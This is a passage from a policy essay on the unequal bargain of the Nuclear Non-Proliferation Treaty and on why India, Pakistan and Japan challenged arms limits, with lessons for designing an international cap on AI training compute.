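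American allies disliked the division too. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss compared the treaty to a new Versailles, and State Department intelligence reported that Italians resented their "second-class status". Several allies objected to a permanent treaty, which Italy's ambassador called an "iron corset". The 25-year term was partly a concession to them, which let a government tell its voters that the sacrifice might not last forever.

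Negotiators also presented the review conferences as a concession. British officials planned to tell the West Germans that reviews would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear states. Alva Myrdal, who led the Swedish delegation, asked what was supposed to happen if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried and failed to make a lack of disarmament explicit grounds for leaving the treaty, and the conferences got no power to act on such a finding.

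The states without nuclear weapons had the most leverage before they signed, yet they won mostly procedures. Harries explains that most of them wanted the treaty more than they wanted to punish the nuclear powers for refusing to disarm. A state that feared AI would have the same weakness in bargaining over a compute cap, because it could not credibly threaten to walk away.

### What Article VI requires

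Article VI obliges every party to pursue negotiations in good faith on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces too. Lawyers disagree about whether honest effort is enough or the parties must eventually succeed.

Ford argues that Article VI requires honest effort rather than success. The drafters used firmer language in earlier articles. Under Articles I and II the parties "undertake not to" do certain things, and under Article III states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections. The verb in Article VI is "pursue", which allows for a party that tries and fails. The preamble supports this reading. In it, the parties envisage eliminating their arsenals as part of a treaty on general disarmament, and they hope international tension will ease to make that possible. Only the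 end of the arms race is given any timing, and that is the vague "at an early date".

The negotiating history supports the same reading, since several governments asked for specific disarmament steps and did not get them. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement".

Ford also thinks the stronger reading is illogical. A negotiation needs at least two willing parties, so if Article VI required results, a state whose rivals refused to bargain would be breaking the treaty through no fault of its own. The article also applies to all treaty members, and few of those without nuclear weapons are working on a treaty for general disarmament, so a strict standard would put most of them in breach as well.

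The main authority for the stronger reading is the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on the hardest part, and the president's casting vote decided it. But all fourteen, including judges from all five nuclear-weapon states, agreed that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. In the court's view, Article VI creates a "twofold obligation" to negotiate and to reach a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects.

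Ford replies that advisory opinions do not bind states, and that nobody had asked the court what Article VI meant. Its remarks on the article were dicta, meaning comments on a matter outside the case, which usually carry little weight. The court said it raised the subject because it thought that lasting disagreement over the legality of such deadly weapons was bad for international law, and that disarmament was the best way to end that disagreement. Mohammed Bedjaoui, the court's president, went further in a separate declaration, arguing that support for disarmament was so widespread, at least formally, that the duty to achieve it had become part of customary law, which applies even to states outside the treaty.

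Daniel Joyner, a law professor at the University of Alabama, bases his defense of the stronger reading on the bargain behind the treaty. The nuclear powers' early drafts dealt only with nonproliferation, and provisions on peaceful uses and disarmament were added only after states without nuclear weapons joined the talks. Joyner concludes that the treaty is a contract with three equal purposes. In a 2011 debate at the Carnegie Endowment, he added that the arms control talks held so far were not disarmament negotiations, so the nuclear-weapon states were in breach. The Arms Control Association published a review of his book that accuses him of choosing his facts selectively. Ford (2011), in *Misinterpreting the NPT*, calls Joyner's case the best legal argument yet for a view Ford rejects.

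Ford makes the stronger argument about results. Governments tried to write a duty to disarm into the treaty, but the nuclear powers refused to accept one. Joyner explains well why the states without nuclear weapons feel cheated, but the fact that they would not have signed without Article VI doesn't make its wording any stronger.

Even on Ford's reading, a state that makes no good-faith effort to negotiate is breaking the treaty, though he concedes that judging a government's sincerity is subjective. He also acknowledges that this test can give odd results. A state complies if it negotiates sincerely while the arms race gets worse, but it might technically be in breach if it ends the race without negotiating. A follower offered a conditional halt on AI should therefore look closely at how the halt would end, because a promise to negotiate about lifting it would be worth far less than a condition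 for relaxing it that a third party could check.

### What became of the promise

Measured by the number of warheads, the nuclear powers have disarmed substantially. The American stockpile peaked at about 32,500 in 1967, according to the figures Ford uses, and the Soviet stockpile had reached 36,300 by 1980. By the usual estimates, the world total has fallen 83%, from a peak of about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now. Most of the decline came after the Cold War, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and unilateral cuts by each.

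The treaty promised the non-nuclear states an end to the two classes as well as smaller arsenals, but none of the five recognized nuclear states has given up its weapons. An AI agreement could go wrong in the same way. The leading states might make real cuts in their chips or training runs and still keep a capability that no other state is allowed to have.

The 25-year conference met in New York in 1995. Article X let it extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, by a simple majority. The have-nots therefore had the votes to choose a short extension and demand results before the next one. On May 11 the conference made the treaty permanent. In return the have-nots got a more thorough review process, a commitment to finish a test-ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution in favor of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test-ban treaty was ready on time but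 has never entered into force.

Harries thinks the extension made states safer, because each could now count on its neighbors' restraint for good. But it also removed a safety valve and turned an uneasy compromise into a permanent system. The ten-year term in Waslekar's proposed AI ceiling would give lagging states the kind of leverage the have-nots gave up in 1995.

For a while the promise seemed to be getting more specific. In 2000 the parties agreed on 13 practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals, a moratorium on nuclear tests and the implementation of START II, a treaty on American and Russian reductions. START II never took effect, and Ford argues that the steps were a political statement that created no legal duties. In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan (Gaillot 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail*), but no review conference since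 then has agreed on a substantive document.

The next two conferences collapsed over regional disputes. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Withholding consensus is the only real leverage the review process gives states without nuclear weapons, but both times a nuclear-weapon state withheld it.

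Many have-nots had meanwhile pursued a separate treaty. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces this effort from the court's opinion and Article VI to a General Assembly resolution in 2016. On July 7, 2017, governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party on equal terms. It took effect in January 2021. The have-nots were able to write a fair treaty without the nuclear-armed states, but none of those states has joined, so it does not bind them.

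New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. This left the two largest arsenals without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

The eleventh review conference opened two months later and ended on May 22, again without agreement. Its president, Vietnam's Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". He never put the final draft to the parties because he knew there was no consensus. The biggest obstacle was a sentence that ruled out nuclear weapons for Iran. American diplomats insisted on keeping it, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA inspection.

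Observers disagree about how much of the failure Iran explains. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, regards all three failures as deadlocks over a single regional issue and thinks review conferences should not focus on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming Iran conceals the draft's own shortcomings, which Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes in detail. The five nuclear-weapon states removed language that called on them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, along with milder requests for transparency. Only a vague call for constructive dialogue remained.

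Both accounts can be true, but the second matters more for the disarmament promise. If Iran had dropped its objection, the conference might have adopted a text that committed the nuclear powers to less than the 2000 and 2010 texts did. The second account also creates a problem for Ford's reading. A government can reject a sentence in a conference document and still negotiate in good faith elsewhere, but in 2026 New START had lapsed, talks among the five had stalled, and all five had resisted a request to do what Article VI already requires even on the weaker reading.

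The treaty still has its members' support, however. Harries suggested in 2015 that the have-nots would be turning against the bargain if they refused en masse to attend the reviews, or if traditional supporters were no longer willing to affirm the treaty's value. Neither happened at the New York conference, where the parties expressed general support for the treaty throughout. But the divisions remained six months later, according to *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026), and the next review is not until 2031.

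### The "nuclear apartheid" charge and the reply

The best-known attack on the two classes came from India, which had refused to join the treaty. Jaswant Singh was a senior adviser to India's prime minister when the country tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), published a few months later in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, defended the tests.

Singh starts from the principle that every nation's security interests are equally legitimate, and he calls the treaty's division of states arbitrary. He then accuses the nuclear powers of inconsistency. If nuclear deterrence works for Western countries, as their refusal to disarm suggests they believe, he argues that it should work for India too, and if their weapons make the world safer, Indian ones should not make it more dangerous. He is especially bitter about the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. In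 his view, it made five countries' arsenals legitimate forever, and the test-ban treaty followed only after those countries had carried out more than 2,000 tests.

Singh's phrase "a sort of international nuclear apartheid" refers to unequal protection as well as to the treaty's two classes. Many countries without nuclear weapons, including most of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Australia, are protected by an ally's. He argues that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. The countries with neither weapons nor a protector were therefore mostly poor former colonies, which gives the word "apartheid" its force. India would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

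Defenders of the treaty usually concede that it is unequal but argue that states without nuclear weapons gain from it anyway. Hudson Institute's *Assessing the NPT Debates So Far* maintains that the treaty's founders expected nonproliferation to serve every party, and the non-nuclear-weapon states perhaps most of all. A country without the bomb usually has more to fear from a rival next door than from a distant superpower. If both rivals stay out, neither has to pay for an arsenal or live within minutes of the other's missiles. Harries's central point is that for most countries, most of the time, the injustice is a much smaller threat than further proliferation.

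The membership figures support the reply. The treaty had 97 parties at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990, according to VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book* (2020), and 182 by the court's 1996 opinion. Many of the early newcomers joined while the superpowers' arsenals were still growing, so they can't have been waiting for disarmament. Some also wanted civilian technology or were under pressure from allies, so the figures don't prove that they joined because of their neighbors' restraint. But NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the wider system around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

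The two sides are partly answering different questions. Singh asks whether the arrangement is fair, and his critics explain why a have-not might accept it even if it isn't. Complaints about fairness also aren't always sincere. Harries notes that some of the governments that pressed hardest for disarmament in the 1960s also wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. A state that objects to an AI cap as discriminatory might likewise be protecting its own program, though that wouldn't make the objection wrong.

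How well the reply applies to AI depends on what governments think a cap prevents. Brazil is clearly safer without an Argentine bomb, but not obviously safer without an Argentine large language model, whose absence might even reduce Brazil's trade. Neighbors' restraint becomes valuable if advanced AI works as a weapon, or if a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, as MIRI believes. Many of the governments discussed at the Stanford workshop consider such dangers remote. They would immediately see what they would lose under a compute cap and have little reason to value the restraint of others, so a cap's sponsors would have to offer them more in other ways than the NPT's sponsors did.

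The reply is also weakest for India, the country that made the charge. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and the treaty let China keep its bomb. Pakistan stayed out of the treaty altogether, and Singh accused China of helping it to build nuclear weapons. Signing would have bound India without restraining either of the neighbors it feared most. By 1995 only India, Israel and Pakistan had nuclear capabilities and no legal commitment against using them to build weapons.

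## Whether unequal treaties led excluded states to build

India had dangerous neighbors as well as a grievance, so its bomb alone isn't enough evidence that unequal treaties lead states to build weapons. If inequality were the main cause, aggrieved states should have started building when a treaty excluded them, whether or not they had an armed rival. Three governments openly challenged an arms limit because it favored others: India, Pakistan and, before nuclear weapons existed, Japan. Each demanded equal status, but was also influenced by fear of a particular rival and by domestic politics.

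### India from 1964 to 1998

India's nuclear program is older than the NPT. According to Singh, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri, who died two years before the treaty was finished, began looking into an underground nuclear explosion with China's 1962 attack in mind.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called it peaceful. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compares three reasons for building: a military threat, the interests of politicians and scientists at home, and the prestige of the weapon. Sagan thinks domestic politics best explains the 1974 test. If India had been driven by fear of China, it should have hurried after China's 1964 test instead of waiting ten years. Indira Gandhi made the decision with a small circle of advisers during strikes and unrest, and her popularity rose sharply after the test. The device was also a poor weapon. According to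 Kampani (1998), in *From Existential to Minimum Deterrence*, it took about two years to assemble and only a transport aircraft could have carried it.

Details that came out after 1998 give security a larger role than Sagan could have known. Kampani reports that India's main nuclear laboratory began making plutonium cores soon after the 1974 test, on orders from the prime minister's office. In 1988 Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi reportedly authorized usable weapons, a decision Kampani describes as a hedge against regional nuclear threats, and by 1990 India had a small secret arsenal. The NPT's terms had been the same since 1970, so they can't explain why India acted in 1988. Pakistan's progress explains the timing better, since its chief nuclear scientist had all but announced a Pakistani bomb in a 1987 interview.

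The NPT became permanent in May 1995, while negotiators in Geneva were working on a ban on all nuclear tests. That winter Indian Prime Minister Narasimha Rao authorized new tests, then held back after the United States detected the preparations by satellite and objected.

A test ban, like a low compute ceiling, applies to everyone but lets states that are ahead keep what they have already learned. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and India only one. Early in 1996 India tabled three papers that tied the ban to a timetable for disarmament, according to the Acronym Institute. In June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the conference that India could not accept that some countries might rely on nuclear weapons while others were denied the right. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) also records her second argument,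 that India's neighbors were continuing their weapons programs and India would not restrain its own capability while others kept theirs.

India blocked the text in August. RFE/RL (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it only wanted to keep its nuclear option. India did want to keep that option, but a government can also resent a rule that burdens it more than others. Other countries were thinking about the deadline too. France held its last series of tests between September 1995 and January 1996, and China tested until July 1996. Both were recognized nuclear powers with no inequality to complain of, and both finished testing shortly before they signed the ban.

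India tested five nuclear devices on May 11 and 13, 1998, two months after the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) came to power. Kampani argues that no new threat explains the timing. India and China had shelved their border dispute, India had moved some mountain divisions away from the frontier, and two former prime ministers said the country had faced no threat when they left office that March. He says the BJP wanted to use nuclear nationalism to set itself apart from other parties, and that it had allies among strategists and weapons scientists who stood to gain prestige and money.

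Singh denied that domestic politics was the motive, arguing that a single simple explosion would have pleased voters, whereas India tested a range of designs. This counts against a purely electoral explanation, but the scientists had their own reasons to want a range. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that nuclear weapons were essential to security, and to a public thirst for international recognition. It says another government might well have done the same. Rao's order in 1995 supports this, because he led the rival Congress party.

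India therefore built its arsenal mainly out of fear of China and Pakistan, while status and the treaties of 1995 and 1996 help explain why it stopped hiding its weapons. This is useful but limited evidence for the hedging argument. The approach of a permanent limit pushed India toward a test, but India could respond quickly because its scientists had been making weapons for years.

### Pakistan and the freeze on bomb material

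The nuclear proposal most like a compute cap is the fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It would limit an input instead of the weapon, and it would apply to every country. The version most nuclear powers prefer would leave existing stocks alone. The United States, Russia, Britain and France already have more of this material than they need, and all four have announced that they no longer produce it for weapons.

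The Conference on Disarmament, the 65-member body in Geneva that would negotiate the treaty, works by consensus. In May 2009 it agreed on a program of work that included these talks. Pakistan accepted the program but has blocked the talks from starting ever since. Its diplomats argue that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock of usable material. They also point to the exemption from nuclear trade rules that supplier countries gave India in 2008. India can now import uranium for its power reactors, which leaves more of its own for bombs. Pakistan says it would negotiate a treaty that also covered existing stocks.

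Pakistan kept building while it blocked the talks. It had one plutonium production reactor at Khushab in 1998 and added three more by about 2015. By common estimates, each country now has roughly 170 to 180 warheads, so the delay served Pakistan well. If the treaty had taken effect in 2010, Pakistan would have had to stop with far less plutonium.

Status played a small part in this. Pakistan has always measured itself against India, and it is not demanding equality with the United States, whose arsenal is more than twenty times as large. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto launched the weapons program in January 1972, weeks after India's army helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. Pakistan long offered to join the NPT if India did. It tested its bombs on May 28 and 30, 1998, just over two weeks after India's tests.

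Domestic politics makes compromise harder. The Nautilus Institute's *Think Again* (1998) notes that Indian and Pakistani leaders had both come to see the test ban as in their national interest, yet politicians in each country feared that signing would make them look weak. In Pakistan the army controls the nuclear program, and any civilian government would find it very hard to defend a treaty that favored India.

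A negotiator working on compute caps should expect the same comparison. The state most likely to obstruct a cap may be one that is gaining on a hostile neighbor and would have to stop just before catching up, rather than the one furthest behind the leader. India would be in that position if a cap took effect while it trailed China.

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

Japan offers the best evidence that status was a motive, because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set out the inequality in numbers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

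Japanese admirals had wanted 70% of the American total instead of 60%, for military as well as symbolic reasons. They assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would need to be about one and a half times as large as the defending fleet. At 70% the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, and at 60% it would be 1.67 times. Japan accepted the lower figure in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. The navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, also knew that Japan could not win a building race. The navy was already taking nearly a third of the national budget.

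The terms improved for Japan under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to smaller ships and gave Japan close to 70% of the American tonnage in those classes, with equality in submarines. Opposition in Japan still grew more violent. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi in November 1930, and naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai in May 1932. The navy then forced out many of the senior officers who had supported the treaties. By 1934 Japan had seized Manchuria and announced that it would leave the League of Nations, and its government demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. When they refused, Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the Washington limits ended two years later. In 1937 Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the 35,000 tons the old treaty had allowed.

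Japan left after the treaty's terms had improved, so the ratio alone does not explain the break. By then, different people controlled policy in Tokyo, and they had different plans for China. But the ratio gave the treaty's opponents a slogan that anyone could understand, and supporters had trouble answering it because the treaty's benefit was that the United States had not built more ships.

Those ships appeared once the limits were gone. In 1940 Congress voted to expand the US Navy by about 70%. In 1941 Japanese planners put their fleet at around 70% of the American one and expected that ratio to fall to about 30% by 1944. The unequal treaty had restrained the stronger country more than the weaker one, and leaving it put Japan in a worse position than the 5:5:3 ratio had.

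### States that gave up the option

India, Pakistan and Japan are a biased sample because all three rebelled. More than thirty states have explored nuclear weapons, but only nine have them now. Five of the states that stopped had made some progress toward a bomb.

| Country | How far it got | What moved it | Joined the NPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Weapon designs and plans to produce plutonium | Cost, opposition inside the governing party, an expectation of American help | 1970 |
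| South Korea | Early weapons research and a deal for a French plutonium plant | American threats to reactor finance and the alliance | 1975 |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Cuban troops leaving Angola, the end of apartheid, a wish to end its isolation | 1991 |
| Argentina | Secret uranium enrichment, announced in 1983 | Civilian rule and a settlement with Brazil | 1995 |
| Brazil | A secret military enrichment program | Civilian rule and a settlement with Argentina | 1998 |

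Bell (2023) lists Sweden and South Korea, along with West Germany and Taiwan, among the countries that Washington coerced or persuaded out of their nuclear programs. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had started looking into a bomb after the United States withdrew a division of troops. The United States could frighten him into giving up the idea because it still protected South Korea and could withdraw that protection.

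Argentina and Brazil are the most informative pair, since they had both a grievance and a rivalry but still gave up the option of building a bomb. For two decades both refused to join the NPT because they considered it discriminatory. An Argentine diplomat called it "the disarmament of the disarmed." Then both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect the plants. Both later joined the treaty, Brazil three years after the 1995 conference had made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent. The treaty was no fairer than before, but both countries now had civilian governments and less reason to fear each other.

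Status can also be a reason to give up weapons. South Africa's new government wanted the country to be respectable after years as an outcast, and at the 1995 conference its diplomats helped broker the deal that extended the treaty. A government that wants status will build weapons or renounce them depending on which choice other governments admire.

The grievance did keep Argentina and Brazil out of the treaty for a generation. Brazil still declines to accept the Additional Protocol, a stricter set of inspections, and its defense strategy links any new obligations to progress on disarmament by the nuclear powers. Brazil has no bomb and is not trying to build one, but it cooperates less than it could.

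### Research on building and on cooperation

Researchers have tried to measure whether the behavior of the nuclear powers affects the spread of nuclear weapons. Much of their disagreement comes from confusing whether a state builds them with whether it helps stop others from doing so.

The simplest test uses the size of the American arsenal. Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, compared its size in each year from 1945 to 2011 with whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to states without the bomb, and how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no relationship with any of these, and the result held when he measured the arsenal in other ways or used only part of the data. In his view, security, economics and politics explain what states do, and the American arsenal adds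 almost nothing to the explanation. New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* makes the same point more informally, noting that proliferation problems grew worse over two decades while the superpowers' arsenals shrank rapidly.

Kroenig's result is good evidence that an American arsenal of 30,000 warheads instead of 5,000 doesn't lead other states to start bomb programs. It is weaker evidence about inequality, because an arsenal of 5,000 still leaves some states with nuclear weapons and others without, and the study covers no year in which the United States gave up its weapons. Security Council votes are also a narrow measure of cooperation, because only 15 states have a seat at any time and most nonproliferation work happens through inspections, export controls and sanctions.

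In a 2012 article, Jeffrey Knopf sorted the ways in which disarmament might or might not affect the spread of nuclear weapons under five headings (security, institutions and bargaining, norms, domestic politics, and psychology) and assessed how far each argument could apply. He did not run a statistical test. His own summary, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes a direct link, in which the nuclear powers' behavior leads another state to build weapons, from an indirect one, in which resentful states refuse to help enforce the rules and so make it easier for others to build them.

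Knopf finds that no single logic covers every case. A state worried about a regional rival may not care what Washington does, but the rival may itself be a recognized nuclear power, as China is for India. He is most persuaded by the fairness argument, which holds that people who feel cheated will often refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them. A government may therefore reject tougher inspections even though it would hate to see its neighbor get a bomb. He also says states without the bomb care less about how many warheads the nuclear powers have than about signs that those powers mean to keep some forever. He expects disarmament to have a modest overall effect and grants that deep American cuts could push allies toward building their own bombs if they lost faith in American protection.

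A bipartisan American commission reached a similar view in 2009. In its report, quoted in Reif (2013), the commission doubted that American nuclear cuts would move North Korea or Iran, but warned that other nations might show less restraint, or give less support to nonproliferation, if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps. The commission included well-known conservatives, so the view had support outside the disarmament movement.

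It is hard to establish whether the NPT itself kept countries from building nuclear weapons, because countries that don't want them are more likely to join. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries want the bomb and will build one whether or not they sign. The other 80 all join the treaty, and so do 10 of the 20. Then 10 of the 90 members build, or 11%, compared with all 10 non-members. The treaty looks extremely effective even though it changed no country's decision to build.

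Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tried to correct for this. They estimated each government's general willingness to accept treaty commitments from its record of joining other agreements, then controlled for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann and Lupu concluded that the treaty had played an important part in limiting their spread. The correction is only as good as the estimate, and a government might readily join treaties on whaling and air travel while privately planning to build a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites the pair's summary of 13 earlier studies, which had produced mixed results, and examines whether statistics can settle the matter.

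The Rising Powers Initiative describes another study, which treats proliferation as a process that can be reversed. The nonproliferation regime discouraged states without a program from starting one, but it made states that had one less likely to give it up. Giving up a program is a bigger step when the rules forbid restarting it. A compute cap might have both effects, deterring countries without a national AI program from starting one and making countries that have one more reluctant to give it up.

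Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) use a mathematical model of states' choices to explain the treaty as a product of power. In the model, most states would rather live in a world where few countries have the bomb, and will give up their own chance at it if they trust that others will be stopped. A few want it regardless. The superpowers can coerce these states only if there are few of them, because coercion takes a lot of resources, and only if both superpowers take part, because otherwise either could gain by arming its friends. The bargain that most states accepted and the threats that a few received therefore depended on each other. Coe and Vaynman checked the model against the history of the negotiations and data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

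Besides making threats, both superpowers offered some of their clients rewards for signing the treaty. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined partly to get Western nuclear technology.

Historians find the model too simple. In Maddux's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of scholars' reviews, Leopoldo Nuti argues that the superpowers cooperated mainly because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to settle the German question, and less because of trouble with nuclear-armed allies. He also cites Soviet documents on India. Moscow had pushed hard for the treaty because of West Germany, but it did not criticize India's 1974 test, since West Germany had already signed and a nuclear India might help to balance China. The superpowers colluded only where it suited them, and India escaped their controls partly because the Soviet Union did not mind its test.

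This research suggests that inequality alone seldom leads a state to build, and that rivals, protectors and threats explain more. Inequality has a clearer effect on cooperation, where a government risks little by refusing and can cite a broken promise as its reason.

### What carries over to a compute cap

AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that push the hedging motive in different directions.

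Most of AI's value is civilian. The NPT forbids bombs but allows nuclear power stations, so a country that signed gave up very little of its economy. A training cap can't separate military from civilian uses this way, because the same run that teaches a model to translate Hindi also teaches it to write software, and perhaps to hack it. A cap would therefore hurt hospitals, banks and tax offices in excluded countries, even those with no military rival. Sweden and Brazil would find it harder to forgo competent AI than to forgo a bomb. This strengthens the motive to build before a cap, but it also means that most countries building AI would do so even if no cap were expected.

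Dependence on imported chips and foreign models would give a country a strong reason to prepare for a compute cap, but it may also discourage the country from defying one already in force. In the nuclear case, Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that civilian programs give a state more technical ability but also make a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more painful. A country whose economy runs on foreign chips and models would be similarly exposed.

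The moving threshold mostly weakens the motive to build. A state that missed an AI cut-off could wait for training to require less compute, whereas a state that missed the NPT's cut-off could not count on a similar fall in the plutonium needed for a bomb. Apertus used about six times as much compute as the MIRI draft's ceiling allows, but at the threefold yearly improvement cited earlier, Swiss researchers could train an equally good model under that ceiling after about 20 months. A hedge that cost tens of millions of dollars would have given Switzerland a lead of less than two years over a country that had done nothing. This holds only if the ceiling stays fixed and research on training efficiency remains legal. The MIRI draft restricts that research, so under its terms missing the cut-off could matter for decades.

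A cap can also bind the leaders, which the NPT never did. This weakens the motive to build, and Japan's experience shows how much it might. A country with a small industrial base gains more from a limit on its strongest competitor than it loses from a limit on itself, even if the ratio is insulting. A high ceiling that stops American and Chinese companies first would give a middle power little reason to hurry. Governments would still have to explain that to voters, who will notice the ratio but not the models that the cap prevented.

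Concentrated chip production gives excluded states more reason to prepare for a cap, but it also makes their preparations easier to block. Pakistan got around supplier controls by smuggling an entire enrichment plant out of Western Europe in pieces, according to Kampani, and then learned to make the parts itself. A centrifuge plant goes on producing bomb material for years. Chips can be smuggled too, as the flow into China shows, but they wear out and fall behind newer ones, and a buyer can't use them to make more. An excluded state would therefore have almost no way to catch up after a cap, which makes preparing in advance more valuable. But the few chip suppliers can see the orders coming and refuse them, so the sensible hedge is a stock of chips instead of a national model.

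The concentration would also make a cap easier to enforce than the NPT if the United States and China cooperated. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, each would have to trust the other not to supply favored clients. That trust is scarce now, and a January 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute describes Russia and China as undermining the nonproliferation sanctions they once supported. If one great power enforced a cap while the other secretly sold chips to its clients, a middle power would do better to choose a patron than to build its own model.

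AI capability rises by degrees, and no single event makes a country an AI power. A nuclear test, by contrast, is a distinct event that seismometers record. The NPT could use it to sort states into two classes, and Indira Gandhi and the BJP could celebrate India's tests. An AI treaty might classify states by training compute, chips or test scores, or might not classify them at all. Governments can't aim for a threshold that hasn't been set, which weakens the case for an expensive hedge. The lack of a threshold may still encourage cheap symbolic projects, because almost any government can release a modest chatbot in its own language and call the country an AI power.

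Talks on a compute cap would probably cause a rush like the one before the test ban only among states that are nearly ready. India needed a few weeks to prepare its test shafts because it already had the weapons. A government that already has a data center and trained staff could bring a large training run forward by some months when treaty talks became serious. A country starting from nothing could not finish in time, and the approaching deadline would give it more reason to negotiate than to start building.

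Resentment would also do the most damage during bargaining. The NPT mostly requires non-nuclear states to refrain from building weapons and to admit inspectors to a limited number of nuclear sites. A compute cap would require governments to register chips, open commercial data centers, report what their companies train and revise the rules as algorithms improve. Brazil's refusal of stricter inspections has been tolerable because Brazil is not close to a bomb and uranium plants are few. If twenty governments signed a compute cap and then delayed registering chips, inspectors would be unable to account for a great deal of computing power.

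## Terms that could make a limit acceptable to states that are behind

Governments can resent a cap for different reasons, so a term that satisfies one may do nothing for another. Brazil might insist on an end date, while a smaller country with no plans to train large models might care only about the price of using them. Six grievances recur, and each has a term that addresses it fairly directly.

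| Grievance | Term that answers it | What it would cost the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| The restriction may be permanent | A defined end | Control over how long the rules protect their lead |
| Lost growth | Access to the best permitted models | Some revenue, and the threat of cutting customers off |
| Dependence on suppliers | Guaranteed compute below the cap | Chips and electricity that their own companies want |
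| Exclusion from research | A shared laboratory | Know-how, skilled staff and money |
| Lost income | Payments | Cash from taxpayers or AI companies |
| Rule by others | Votes on thresholds | The power to set the limits alone |

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three things that leading states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. These cover the middle four rows. The first and last rows cost almost nothing, but they limit what the leaders can decide on their own, so they may be the hardest to get.

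### A defined end to the restriction

An end to the cap would be the counterpart of the disarmament talks promised in Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article VI has no deadline, no test of success and no one to judge whether it has been fulfilled. All three could be supplied by a relaxation condition, which is the test that must be met before a cap is raised or a halt is lifted.

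Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for conditions that would end a treaty because it had achieved its purpose. Finke found none in eight sets of arms control and environmental agreements, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris Agreement. These agreements mainly set out what happens when a member wants to leave early, so AI negotiators would have little to copy.

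Finke judges possible conditions by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** the condition should show whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it on paper.
- **Verifiability:** all parties should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

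The tests conflict. Anyone can verify that a date has passed, but a date doesn't measure safety. Progress in safety research is a better measure, but experts will disagree about how much is enough. Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. A state that is behind would probably rank verifiability higher, because it has few ways to challenge a leading state that insists the danger remains.

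| How the limit could end or loosen | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
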